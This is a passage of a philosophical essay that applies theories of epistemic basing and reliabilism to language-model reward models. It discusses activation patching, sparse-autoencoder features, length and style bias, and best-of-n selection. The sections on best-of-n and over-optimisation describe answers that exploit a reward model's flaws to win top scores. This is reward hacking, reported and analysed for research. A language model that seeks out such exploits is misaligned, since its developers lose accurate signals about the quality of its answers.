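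McCain's answer also depends on which states we list. If we left out Rosa's belief that the shop is closed, her belief about the shutters would become a direct cause. For people, he says, the list should contain whatever could justify or undermine the belief, which mostly means mental states. What to list for a neural network is much less clear. If the list includes the whole hidden state after every layer, only the last hidden state is a direct cause of the score, and nothing the network computed earlier can be a basis.

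### Swain's counterfactual account

Marshall Swain's account is broader in two ways. It counts a reason for a reason as a basis for the belief, however long the chain, so the shutters qualify. It also counts some reasons that did not cause the belief but would have in other circumstances, which Swain included to cover the reasoning of Lehrer's lawyer.

A table with four corner legs and one in the middle illustrates the second idea. If the corner legs could hold up the table alone, and so could the middle leg, the table's standing is genuinely overdetermined. Suppose instead that the middle leg is slightly too short to touch the floor. It doesn't support the table, but it would if someone sawed off the other four. Swain calls a reason in roughly this position a *pseudo-overdeterminant*. It doesn't cause the belief, but if the actual causes had been absent and the person had still had both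 the reason and the belief, the reason would have caused the belief.

Tolliver's intended counterexample to this definition is the student who calculates the time of a pendulum's swing from its length. Tolliver claims that if she had not measured the length but had somehow had both beliefs anyway, her belief about the time would have caused her belief about the length. If so, Swain has to say that her belief about the length is based on her belief about the time, which is backwards.

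A defender of Swain could reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests, that the student would first have to do a new calculation, and that the definition should not allow such a large change in her situation. But Swain handles the lawyer case by imagining away an overwhelming desire to believe that the client is guilty. If one line of arithmetic is too large a change, it is hard to see why removing that desire is small enough.

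### A toy evaluator

A very simple evaluator shows how these accounts apply to a verdict. It compares two answers by calculating a margin:

m = 3c + 2l

Here c is the difference in correctness. It is 1 if only the first answer is correct, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if both or neither are. The difference in length, l, is measured in hundreds of words and is positive if the first answer is longer. The evaluator prefers the first answer if the margin is positive and the second if it is negative. Suppose also that the evaluator measures correctness perfectly, which no real reward model does.

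| Case | c | l | Margin | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is 100 words longer | 1 | 1 | 5 | The correct one |
| The same, with correctness removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | Still the first |
| The same, with length removed | 1 | 0 | 3 | Still the first |
| Correct answer is 200 words shorter | 1 | −2 | −1 | The wrong one |

When the correct answer is also longer, removing either feature lowers the margin but leaves the preference unchanged. If we use a simple test that counts a feature as a cause only when the preference would have been different without it, then neither feature caused the preference. That can't be right, because nothing else could have caused it.

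McCain's test gives a better result. With c at 1, any l above −1.5 leaves the first answer preferred, so 0 is in the redundancy range for length. If we set l to 0 and then change c from 1 to 0, the margin falls from 3 to 0 and the preference disappears, so correctness is an actual cause as well as a direct one. It also meets the third condition, because it gives a margin of 3 on its own. The verdict is therefore based on correctness, just as Sally's belief is based on her reason despite her wish. Length is also a direct and actual cause, but it is a poor reason for thinking an answer better, so it can't justify the verdict.

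Swain reaches the same conclusion in fewer steps. Each feature causes the preference and is sufficient for it, so this is genuine overdetermination and the verdict is based on both features.

His account becomes less plausible if we change the evaluator so that it compares lengths and uses correctness only to break ties. It prefers a longer correct answer because it is longer. But it has also stored the fact that the answer is correct, and that would have produced the same preference if the lengths had been equal. Swain has to count correctness as a basis for this verdict, even though it did nothing to produce it. (McCain says that his theory can also deal with cases in which one cause pre-empts another, and leaves the details to Woodward.)

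When the correct answer is 200 words shorter, the original evaluator scores the wrong one higher. Length is the basis for this verdict on either account. If we set l to 0, the margin becomes 3 and the correct answer wins, whereas correctness only counts against this verdict. A wrong answer beats a correct one whenever it is more than 150 words longer. McCain's conditions concern what produced a particular verdict, so how the evaluator would score other pairs doesn't show that its correct verdict was badly held.

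Some real reward models have explicit features of this kind. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) added four measurements to what language models extract from the text: length, toxicity, whether the answer is a refusal, and how similar it is in meaning to the prompt. Models using only the text scored below 0.74, and the best model with the added features reached 0.84, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They found that single features had weak effects but that combinations of them mattered. The toy evaluator leaves out such combinations, since its formula adds 2 points for an extra 100 words whatever else is true of the answer.

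### Contributions and causes inside a reward model

In most reward models no one has labelled the features, so researchers must look for them inside the network. Nadaf's *reward-lens*, a single-author preprint, compares two ways of doing this in two 32-layer models. One is Skywork's model with 8 billion parameters, and the other is ArmoRM, which is similar in size and combines 19 separate ratings into one score.

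Each layer has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a component called an MLP, which transforms the information at each token. Both add their output to the hidden state. The final hidden state is therefore a sum, and since the head is linear, the score is a sum too:

r = w·h₀ + w·a₁ + w·m₁ + … + w·a₃₂ + w·m₃₂ + b

Here h₀ is the hidden state before the first layer, and a and m are the outputs of the attention and MLP components. *Attribution* means reading each term as its component's contribution. Nadaf did this for about 695 preference pairs per model, taken from a public benchmark and covering helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. The last MLP was almost always among the ten largest contributors.

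*Activation patching* is an intervention. Nadaf ran a model on the preferred answer but replaced one component's activity with its activity on the rejected answer, then measured how much the score changed. Testing all 64 components takes about half an hour per pair, and he patched only three pairs for each model, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety.

If components with large contributions also had large effects, the rank correlation between the two would be close to 1. The mean correlation was −0.256 for the Skywork model and −0.027 for ArmoRM. For the Skywork model's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs contributed most (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but patching had the largest effects in the first two layers, where replacing the first MLP changed the score by 30.31. Six pairs are too few to say how large the disagreement usually is, but they show that a large contribution can't be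 assumed to be an important cause.

A network with three components shows how this can happen. An early component detects that the answer divides by the right number of people and adds 0.1 to the score. A late component responds to the early one and adds 3. A backup also responds to the early component, but adds 3 only if the late one has added nothing. The score is 3.1. If we remove the late component, which contributes the most, the backup replaces it and the score is still 3.1. If we remove the early component, which contributes only 0.1, the score falls to 0. The size of a component's contribution can therefore differ greatly from the effect of removing it.

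Nadaf explains his results by redundancy of this kind. That explanation fits the last MLP badly, because only a normalization step and the linear head come after it, and neither can act as a backup. A simpler possibility is that a component adds the same amount to both answers' scores. If it adds 5.6 to each, it contributes a lot to both scores but nothing to the preference between them, so swapping its activity makes no difference.

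Patching one component at a time also falls short of McCain's test. In the three-component network, removing the late component has no effect only because the backup can change in response. If we hold the backup at its actual value of 0, removing the late component lowers the score from 3.1 to 0.1, so the late component is an actual cause. A patching effect of zero therefore does not prove that a component is not a cause, just as the toy evaluator's unchanged preference did not prove that correctness was not a cause. To test whether a component is a cause, researchers would need to patch it while holding possible backups fixed.

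### Reasons and what carries them

Even if researchers did all this and found that the MLP in layer 12 was a direct and actual cause of a verdict, it would be odd to call that MLP the model's reason. McCain considers a similar case about brains, in which Sally's reasons cause her belief through a brain state that corresponds to no mental state. He holds that her belief is still based on her reasons, because basing depends on how her mental states are related, however the neurons that realize them behave.

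By the same standard, a component can at most represent a reason, and the reason would be what its activity represents, for example that the answer divides by the right number. One component may represent many such things, and several components may together represent one. Replacing a component's activity with its activity on another answer may therefore change its representation of the arithmetic, tone and layout together, so the replacement isolates the component without isolating any single reason.

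Researchers have tried to isolate reasons by looking for directions in the hidden state that correspond to concepts. Nadaf extracted six such directions and added each to the Skywork model's hidden state. Adding "confidence" raised the score, but adding "hedging" raised it nearly as much. Confidence and hedging are opposites, so the two directions probably share something that neither label describes.

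A more systematic method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rewrite the hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and to reconstruct the hidden state from that list. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, will have a single recognizable meaning.

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built such a list into a reward model called SARM. They trained the autoencoder on activity from halfway through a language model as it processed about a billion tokens of general text. They then discarded the model's later layers and put a linear head directly on the features, so the score is the sum of each feature's strength times its weight. The largest version has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 can be active at once. It scored 73.6 on a standard benchmark for reward models,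 compared with 71.8 for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered SARM's score to 68.4.

SARM largely removes the difference between a feature's contribution to the score and its causal effect. After computing the features, SARM only sums their contributions, so no later component can compensate for a missing feature, and setting an active feature to zero changes the score by exactly that feature's contribution. SARM's features are also direct causes in McCain's sense. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of a safety feature, the scores of good answers to safety prompts rose, and most other scores hardly moved. The rise follows from the arithmetic, but the small effect on most other scores is evidence that the feature is selective.

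The meaning of the features is less certain. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote their labels after reading passages that activated them. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "ethical considerations". The passages that activate it include a warning never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also a stock closing line that invites further questions. The feature might therefore track ethics or just the polite manner in which assistants discuss it, and these would be very different reasons for a high score.

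Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, analysed reward models they had trained on about 102,000 preference pairs, mostly about safety. They searched their autoencoder's 16,384 features for those that were much more active in preferred answers than in rejected ones, or the reverse, and kept the 32 that GPT-4o rated most relevant to safety. GPT-4o's ratings matched human ratings more than 80 per cent of the time on a sample of 500 features.

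They then used these features to find the 5 per cent of pairs in the smaller model's training data where the preferred answer looked safest compared with the other answer. They reversed the recorded preference in those pairs and trained a new model. Its safety score was 71.76, down from 92.30, while its score for general chat rose slightly. Reversing a random 5 per cent left the safety score at 92.84. The features therefore identify pairs that matter for learning about safety. But Shi and colleagues changed the training data, not the features of a trained model, so the experiment does not show that those features caused the model's verdicts.

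GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as representing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, yet the feature is more active in the preferred, safer answers. Perhaps it responds to answers that name a harm in order to refuse or criticize it.

### Length and style

Length is easier to study because no one needs to guess what it means. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures it by counting characters, and other aspects of style by counting paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the symbols for bold type. Researchers can then change these features without changing an answer's correctness.

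Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with school maths problems and five reward models. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 to 180 words on average), and a wordier version of the correct answer, averaging 477 words. An older model did no better than chance when the correct and wrong answers had similar lengths, but usually chose the correct answer when it was the wordy one. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Fein and colleagues connect this with training data that developers had selected to remove the preference for length.

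Like Ana with her lucky number, the older model is a real example of correct verdicts with a bad basis. Correctness made little or no difference to its verdicts when the answers were similar in length, so it must have judged the wordy answers correctly because of their wordiness.

Fein and colleagues also intervened inside the models. They subtracted the average final hidden state for concise correct answers from the average for wordy ones, which gave them a direction p of length 1. They then removed that direction before the linear head calculated the score:

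h′ = h − (p·h)p

This narrowed the gap between the models' accuracy on concise and on wordy correct answers without lowering their overall accuracy. Because the head comes next, the method tests a direct cause in real models, as setting l to 0 does in the toy evaluator. Admissions of uncertainty were also a problem. When a correct answer began with one, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average.

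Newer results suggest that style can override quality. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, tested five reward models on RM-Bench-Hard, a benchmark in which the better answer has the plainer style. The models averaged 52.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50. On a second test, built from human preferences that conflict with style, they averaged about 33 per cent. Liu and colleagues then edited only the weights of the models' linear heads, to make them less sensitive to attributes such as length and confidence. Average accuracy rose by 8.3 percentage points on the first test and 18.0 on the second. One model rose from 20.3 to 56.05 per cent on the second test, so those attributes had decided a large share of its verdicts.

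Correcting for one attribute may leave others in place. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes reward models as relying on several correlated features that each carry some information about quality, and notes that longer answers are over-represented among the preferred answers in training data. A model trained on such data may favour the same wordy answer for its length, layout and confident tone. Removing length alone might change few verdicts, for the same reason that removing it from the toy evaluator's first pair changed nothing.

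### A bad reason or no reason

Some verdicts may have no basis, not even a bad one such as length. Suppose the toy evaluator receives two correct answers of equal length. The margin should be 0, but a rounding error makes it 0.0001, so the evaluator prefers the first. The rounding error caused the preference, but it is not a reason for it because it represents nothing about either answer.

McCain's first two conditions do not make this distinction. He presents them as a general account of basing, but read literally, they count any direct and actual cause as a basis. He allows that a ray from Alpha Centauri acting on Sally's mind can be such a cause, so a belief the ray produced would be based on it. To avoid this, the account must specify which causes are reasons. Critics press causal accounts on the same point, charging that they admit mindless mechanisms. For justified belief, McCain answers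 that reasons are mental states that support the belief. A bad reason gives no support, so it has to qualify as a reason in some other way, perhaps because the believer treats it as bearing on the question.

This complicates the case of length. A network might represent an answer as long and credit it for being thorough. That would be a bad reason, though an understandable one, given how often the longer answer won in training. Alternatively, reading more tokens might push the hidden state in a direction that the head happens to score highly, in which case length would work more like the ray. Fein and colleagues' correction would work in either case, so its success does not decide between them. A better test would be to use a prompt that asks for a one-sentence answer. If the model were giving credit for thoroughness, a long answer should gain less from its length than usual, whereas a side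 effect of the number of tokens would probably remain.

An evaluator's mistakes also help show whether it has a bad basis or none. An evaluator that decided by rounding errors would be right about half the time, however its developers chose the pairs. The five models that averaged 33 per cent were wrong far too often for that, so something about the answers was leading them to the wrong one.

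## Mr Truetemp and the implanted thermometer: justification from reliability alone

A verdict decided by a rounding error has no basis, and on the common view of doxastic justification, a belief without a basis can't be justified. Reliabilists reject that view because they require a process that tends to yield true beliefs, not a basis. Verdicts decided by a rounding error still wouldn't be justified, since they are right only half the time. But if an evaluator is nearly always right, a reliabilist can call its verdicts justified without finding out what they are based on, or whether they are based on anything.

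### Goldman's theory

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, first shows that a guarantee of truth is not enough to justify a belief. In his example, Humperdink is learning logic from Elmer Fraud, whom he has no reason to trust. Fraud teaches that any statement made up of at least 40 alternatives joined by "or" is very probably true. Humperdink believes one such statement because of this rule. Its seventh alternative is "I exist", so he can't be wrong in believing it, but he doesn't notice this. His belief is still unjustified, which Goldman attributes to how he formed it.

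Goldman then points out that we call beliefs justified when they come from processes that mostly lead to truth, such as perception, memory and careful reasoning, and unjustified when they come from processes that often lead to error, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization. We also treat beliefs as more justified when they are formed in more reliable ways. Someone who had a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is more justified in believing that he saw one than someone who glimpsed one far away, and beliefs formed from distant glimpses are more often wrong.

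Reasoning needs separate treatment, because even perfect reasoning leads to false conclusions when it starts from false premises. Goldman therefore has one rule for *belief-independent* processes, which take in no beliefs, and another for *belief-dependent* processes, which do:

1. A belief is justified if it results from a belief-independent process that is reliable.
2. A belief is justified if it results from a belief-dependent process that is *conditionally reliable*, meaning that its conclusions are mostly true when its premises are, and if the premises are themselves justified.

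The rule for belief-independent processes does not mention reasons, so, as Bondy and Carter note, a belief can be fully justified without any. Goldman also does not assume that the believer can defend the belief or knows that it is justified. He considers requiring that the believer also think the process is reliable, but rejects this partly because animals and young children would then have no justified beliefs.

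A scalar reward model looks like a belief-independent process, since it takes in text and outputs a number. On Goldman's theory, its verdicts are justified if most of its comparisons are true, whatever features of the answers produced them. Suppose a model preferred the first answer about Jane's apples only because the second contradicts itself. That could be enough for justification if self-contradictory answers are usually worse. Researchers could check the model's reliability by counting its mistakes, which is far easier than finding what caused a score.

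Some of the model's internal states may be beliefs too, such as a state representing that the answer is divisible by three. The last step would then be belief-dependent, and those earlier states would also have to be justified. But the reliability of the layers that produced them could justify them, so the theory still wouldn't require the model to have a reason for every belief.

Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, counts reliabilism among the leading theories of justification and credits it with explaining how justification connects to truth. He also says it faces well-known problems, two of which matter a great deal for evaluators: reliability may not be enough for justification, and it may be unclear which reliability to measure.

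### Truetemp and the clairvoyants

Keith Lehrer published his case against reliabilism in 1990, and *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* quotes it at length. A surgeon implants a tiny device in Mr Truetemp's head without telling him. The device measures the temperature very accurately and makes him think of it. It also makes him accept these thoughts without reflection. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so obsessively, but he never checks a thermometer. He now correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp doesn't know this, since he has no idea whether his thoughts about the temperature are reliable.

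Lehrer's conclusion is about knowledge, and a belief can be justified without being knowledge. But many philosophers think Truetemp's belief isn't justified either. If they are right, reliability alone does not justify a belief.

Laurence BonJour had made a similar objection in 1980. His character Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York City. The belief is true and comes from his clairvoyance, but he has no other evidence about where the President is. As Plantinga summarizes BonJour's complaint in his Gifford Lectures, a person who has no reason to think a belief true is irresponsible in accepting it, even if a reliable process produced it.

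A reward model resembles Truetemp. Its developers have set up a mechanism that produces mostly correct verdicts, and the model has no view about whether the mechanism works. If lacking such a view is what is wrong with Truetemp's belief, the same thing is wrong with the model's verdicts.

BonJour's charge of irresponsibility is harder to apply to a reward model, because it can't withhold a score. Norman could have asked why he suddenly had an opinion about the President and suspended judgement. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, also argues that BonJour's case against theories like Goldman's depends on a highly questionable conception of rationality and responsibility. Lehrer doesn't mention responsibility in his complaint, so it is more serious for an evaluator than BonJour's.

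### Replies to the two cases

A reliabilist can insist that Truetemp and Norman are justified. Few people are comfortable with this, and most replies try to explain what is wrong with the two beliefs while keeping reliability central to the theory.

Goldman's 1979 paper already contains one such explanation. Jones has genuine memories of being seven years old. His parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, tell him falsely that he had amnesia at that age and later developed false memories of it. Jones goes on believing his memories. His beliefs come from a reliable process, but they seem unjustified because he ignores what his parents told him. Goldman therefore adds the condition that the believer must have no other reliable process available that would have led him to give up the belief.

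This condition deals with another of BonJour's clairvoyants, Samantha, who believes that the President is in New York despite strong evidence that he is somewhere else. It helps less with Norman, who has no such evidence to ignore. Goldman could say that Norman should have reflected on how strange his belief was, but he admits that "available" is vague. He also doubts that people must always gather new evidence, so he can't easily fault Truetemp for not buying a thermometer. A scalar reward model meets the condition too easily, because it has only one computation to run and so never has a better process available.

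James Beebe (2004), in *Reliabilism, Truetemp and New Perceptual Faculties*, thinks the case misleads readers because Lehrer left out too much. People who acquire a new perceptual faculty normally go through a long and difficult adaptation. A device that gave Truetemp accurate beliefs about the temperature would have to reproduce the effects of that adaptation, and Beebe finds that readers who realize this stop thinking the beliefs are unjustified. His point is plausible for a sense that someone has learned to use. But Lehrer can stipulate that the surgeon reproduced all those effects overnight, and some readers will still feel that Truetemp was lucky.

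Goldman later suggested that some beliefs need evidence as well as a reliable process, and that a sensation could serve as the evidence. Lyons, also a reliabilist, agrees in *Goldman on Evidence and Reliability* that some beliefs need evidence but argues that only other beliefs can supply it. Suppose the surgeons also give Truetemp an unusual sound in his head, whose pitch rises and falls with the temperature. His belief that it is 104 degrees is now based on a sensation, but it seems no better justified than before. It would be better justified if he had good grounds for believing that the pitch follows the temperature.

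Lyons himself thinks that certain beliefs need support from other beliefs, even if a reliable process produced them. Sacagawea joined the Lewis and Clark expedition in November 1804 and had a six-month-old baby the following August, so most people can work out that she was pregnant when she joined. In Lyons's example, a woman named Sarah was operated on last night without her knowledge, and she now reaches this conclusion through the same steps, all of them unconscious. She has no beliefs about when the baby was born or how long a pregnancy lasts. Lyons thinks her conclusion is unjustified, even though her process is as reliable as everyone else's.

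The verdict on Jane's apples resembles Sarah's conclusion. A person would normally need to believe something about the division to be justified in preferring the first answer, while a reward model may reach that preference through steps that aren't beliefs. But Lyons allows that whether a judgment needs such support depends on the thinker. Some creature might simply see that Sacagawea was pregnant, as a person sees a goat. Unlike Sarah, who is an ordinary human with a strange new ability, a reward model never had any other way of judging answers. Lyons's view therefore leaves the model's case open, and settling it would require an account of which verdicts a network can reach "at a glance".

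*On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* offers a reply from virtue epistemology, which explains justification by the believer's abilities or character. An archer becomes skilled through instruction and long practice. Truetemp has had neither, so he has a reliable process but not a skill. He also shows no curiosity about his odd thoughts, though the paper doesn't blame him for this, because the device caused it.

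If justification depends on practice, a reward model does much better than Truetemp, since training corrects its scores over thousands of comparisons. But practice can't be necessary for every justified belief. The same paper lists sight and memory among the abilities people are born with, and people don't need training to remember what they ate for breakfast.

### Which process?

A single belief is either true or false, so only a type of process can have a success rate. But every belief comes from a process that belongs to many types. Suppose Tomas reads a smudged, handwritten notice on a café blackboard in poor light and comes to believe that the museum closes at six. The process he used was reading, but it was also reading a notice, and reading smudged handwriting in poor light. These types have different success rates, and a reliabilist needs to say which one determines whether Tomas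 is justified. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*.

Goldman himself raised the problem of how narrowly to define a type of belief-forming process. He pointed out that if a type has only one instance, the process is either completely reliable or completely unreliable, and every true belief comes out justified. He had no precise solution, but he suggested that the relevant types are neutral about content. If the Pope were infallible, believing whatever he asserts would be a perfectly reliable process, but Goldman doesn't think that this alone would justify the resulting beliefs. His restriction excludes this process because the process works only on beliefs about what the Pope asserts.

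For a reward model, this restriction gives an odd result. The type "comparing two answers to arithmetic problems" depends on content, so the relevant type would have to be something like "comparing two answers on any subject". A model that judges arithmetic very well and poetry very badly would then have equally justified verdicts on both.

Choosing a narrower process type can change whether a verdict is justified. For example, Liu and colleagues' five reward models were usually wrong on pairs where human preferences conflict with style. Suppose one of them correctly prefers a plain answer to a showy one. If the type is "comparing answers when the better one is plainer", the process is usually wrong, so the verdict is unjustified even though it is true. If the type is "comparing any two answers", the same verdict may be justified.

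According to Christensen's *Three Questions about Leplin's Reliabilism*, the philosopher Jarrett Leplin defines a reliable method as one that wouldn't produce or sustain false beliefs "in normal conditions". It isn't obvious what normal conditions are for an evaluator. They could be the pairs in a public benchmark, the questions that users ask, or the answers of a language model trained to earn high scores from that evaluator.

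The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes *global* reliability, which is a process's success over all or many of its uses, from *local* reliability, which is its success in situations closely linked to the present one. A benchmark score estimates a global kind of reliability, success over the mixture of pairs that the benchmark's makers chose. Someone who relies on a particular verdict usually cares more about local reliability.

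### The best of a hundred answers

Developers often use a reward model to choose the highest-scoring of many candidate answers, a procedure called *best-of-n*. Suppose 2 per cent of a language model's answers happen to exploit a flaw in the reward model. These answers are bad, but they always earn the top score. The reward model ranks all other answers perfectly.

This evaluator is about 96 per cent accurate on random pairs. It makes a mistake only when exactly one of the two answers is an exploit, which happens in about 4 per cent of pairs (2 × 0.02 × 0.98).

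When it chooses among n independent candidates, it chooses an exploit whenever there is at least one among them. The probability of this is

P = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

| Number of candidates | Probability that the chosen answer is an exploit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 16 | 28% |
| 100 | 87% |

The evaluator and the way the language model writes stay the same from the first row to the last, but choosing the highest score selects exactly those answers that the evaluator gets wrong. A benchmark of random pairs would not reveal this, and a benchmark that happened to contain no exploits would show 100 per cent accuracy.

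The example is also a problem for Goldman's two rules. A program can find the best of a hundred answers by comparing the first with the second, the winner with the third, and so on, for 99 comparisons. Each comparison comes from a process that is about 96 per cent reliable, so each is justified. The inference from these comparisons to "this answer is the best of the hundred" is perfectly reliable when the comparisons are true. The conclusion is therefore justified under Goldman's rules, even though such conclusions are false 87 per cent of the time.

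Goldman anticipated this kind of problem in a note. He conceded that a series of fairly reliable processes may be very unreliable as a whole, and that his rules would still count its product as justified. He replied that the rules describe our ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without thinking of such cases, and that one could strengthen them. The natural way to strengthen them is to require that the whole series be reliable. The evaluator's single comparisons could then be justified without its choice of a winner being justified.

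Researchers have measured the same general effect, which they call *over-optimisation*, in real evaluators, which don't have a single flaw with a known frequency. The classic study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and used the smaller models to choose among more and more candidate answers. The smaller models' scores for the chosen answers kept rising, but the large model's scores could rise and then fall. The decline was less severe when the models choosing the answers were bigger or had more training data.

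Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a simple formula fitted the large model's scores under best-of-n:

R = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n) measures how far selection has moved the chosen answers from typical ones. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, ten candidates give d = 1.18 and a score of 0.83. The score peaks at 1 with about 147 candidates, where d is 2. With about 22,000 candidates, d is 3 and the score has dropped to 0.75, lower than with ten.

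Moderate selection can still help. Xu and colleagues got a small gain from choosing among 16 maths solutions, which shows that their evaluator had no flaw as damaging as the toy evaluator's on those problems. The gain doesn't show what would have happened with a thousand candidates.

Training a language model to earn high scores from an evaluator strains the evaluator more than using it to choose among the model's answers, because training can make exploits more common. Goldman discusses a related case, an imaginary world where a benevolent demon arranges for people's wishes to come true, which makes wishful thinking reliable. To avoid saying that wishful thinking justifies beliefs there, Goldman suggests measuring reliability only in environments that nobody has arranged to agree or conflict with the beliefs.

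If training against an evaluator counts as arranging its environment in this way, the mistakes it makes during that training wouldn't affect whether its verdicts are justified. Its verdicts could then be justified but mostly false in the setting developers built it for. It seems better to treat that setting as normal and accept that the verdicts are unjustified there.

### Causes that manifest a trait

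Some philosophers think reliability matters only when it comes from the believer's own ability. Similarly, John Turri holds that a belief is based on a reason only if the reason causes the belief in a way that manifests the believer's cognitive traits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains such a trait as a disposition or habit of forming or sustaining beliefs in certain circumstances, such as inferring "q" from "if p then q" and "p".

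A reward model plausibly has traits in this undemanding sense. If it regularly gives higher scores to answers that divide by the right number, its preference for the first answer about the apples may manifest that habit. A rounding error manifests no habit, so Turri's account can explain why the error is not a basis for the verdict. But regularly giving the top score to an exploit is also a habit, so an exploit that the model represents could count as a reason for the verdict, though a bad one.

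Titus and Carter object that a cause can manifest your traits without being your reason. They imagine a drug that makes people believe running is the most important pastime for their health, and that directs their psychological traits towards running regularly. You take the drug because you believe it will make you a committed runner. Your belief about the drug has then caused your belief about running, and the process manifests your focus and determination. But your reason for believing that running is so important isn't that the drug will make you a committed runner.

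Turri could answer that focus and determination are the wrong kind of trait because they are not habits of forming beliefs. That would deal with the drug as Titus and Carter describe it. But they also mention hypnosis and devices like Truetemp's, which could install a habit of forming beliefs directly. Turri would then have to say when an installed habit becomes your own, which is what many people wonder about Truetemp.

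Titus and Carter see the drug case as one example of a dilemma. If an account of basing describes the process only in general terms, such as causes and dispositions, it will count as basing some processes that give the believer no grasp of how her reasons bear on her conclusion. They raise the same objection to McCain's conditions. Suppose you are outside on a cold day, want to get warm, and therefore believe that you will. Your desire might be good evidence that you will, if you usually manage to satisfy such desires. Whether your belief is justified depends on whether you are responding to that evidence or merely thinking wishfully, and the desire could directly cause the belief either way.

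If an account instead adds a further state, such as a belief that the reasons are good, it faces Titus and Carter's objection to Leite that the state either works blindly or restarts Carroll's regress. They make the same point against Ram Neta, who requires the believer to represent her own move from reason to belief as justifying the belief. They argue that she could have this representation while a blind disposition alone produced the belief.

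### Using what one thinks

Titus and Carter trace the dilemma to the idea that philosophers must explain basing in non-mental terms. They draw an analogy with thermostats. To be a thermostat is to regulate temperature, and learning how a gas heater works explains how a particular thermostat does this, but not what a thermostat is. Likewise, they accept that mental processes ultimately depend on physical ones but deny that describing the physical processes would explain what basing is.

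On their own account, to believe something is to aim at knowing it, though not necessarily consciously. Someone who puts a cake in the oven, sets a timer and takes a nap is still baking a cake, because she is disposed to do whatever baking it still requires. Similarly, a believer is disposed to respond if evidence turns up against her belief. A belief is justified when it is an exercise of a *competence* to know things of a certain kind. A competent person can still be unlucky and form a false belief.

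Exercising a competence involves what Titus and Carter call *proper practical respect* for what it takes to succeed. When the gymnast Simone Biles crosses a balance beam, she responds to the feel of the beam and to shifts in her centre of gravity. This sensitivity is part of how she crosses, and she doesn't need a separate belief about what crossing requires. A careless gymnast might also get across, but without this respect.

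Titus and Carter, like Goldman, allow that a belief can be justified without being based on anything. Innate knowledge, if there is any, might be an example. Basing is a special case in which a person uses something she already thinks to try to know something else. She bases her belief *properly* when she does this competently, as part of exercising a competence to know.

In one respect, this account is less strict than Goldman's rule for reasoning, which requires justified premises. Titus and Carter think that ancient astronomers who followed Ptolemy knew where the stars would be, even if they weren't justified in believing the false theory of the heavens they used to predict it. If they weren't, their predictions would not be justified under Goldman's rule.

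### Does training give an evaluator a competence?

Several features of the account favour a reward model. It doesn't require a meta-belief, and it doesn't exclude a network for being made of arithmetic, since Titus and Carter accept that competences may depend on computational processes. Training also changes the model in response to its errors, which is one way people acquire competences.

But a competence in their sense is a competence *to know*, and training rewards a reward model only for agreeing with recorded preferences, which may be mistaken. A perfectly trained model would therefore be good at predicting what annotators like. A classifier trained on carefully checked solutions comes closer to a competence to know, because its labels record whether the solutions were correct. But the aim of reaching the truth may still belong to the developers and not to the model, just as the aim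 of keeping a room warm belongs to the person who sets the thermostat.

The sleeping baker counts as baking because she would get up if the timer rang, but a scalar reward model has no belief to maintain between scores and can't reconsider a score that someone challenges. A user could add the challenge to the prompt and run the model again, and the new score might differ. That shows some sensitivity to evidence, but it depends on someone else deciding to run the model again.

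The account doesn't escape the generality problem either. Titus and Carter assume that a person who exercises a competence is alert and in a situation that suits it, so an archer's misses in a hurricane don't show that she lacks skill. A defender of the toy evaluator could say that choosing among a hundred answers is an unsuitable situation too. To decide whether this is a fair excuse or an admission that the evaluator can't do its job, we need to know which situations count, and reliabilists face the same question.

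Titus and Carter's guidance is vaguest about bad basing. They say a person bases a belief on something to the extent that we are inclined to say she is really using it in aiming to know. They consider this vagueness a strength because cases of irrational belief vary so much. The vagueness is a drawback when the guidance is applied to a reward model, since people disagree about whether the model uses what it represents in aiming to know anything.

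Their idea of practical respect suggests an experiment with two evaluators that are equally accurate on a maths benchmark. Each compares two answers to a question about Jane's apples, one dividing the 9 apples by 3 and the other by 2, and both evaluators prefer the division by 3. The experimenter then changes the question so that Jane gives all her apples to her two siblings and keeps none. If one evaluator now prefers the division by 2 and the other still prefers the division by 3, the first has a better claim to respond to what a correct answer requires. Goldman can also treat it as better, but only if the process whose reliability he measures includes the altered questions.

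## The visual system's assumption that light comes from above: can a subpersonal state have reasons?

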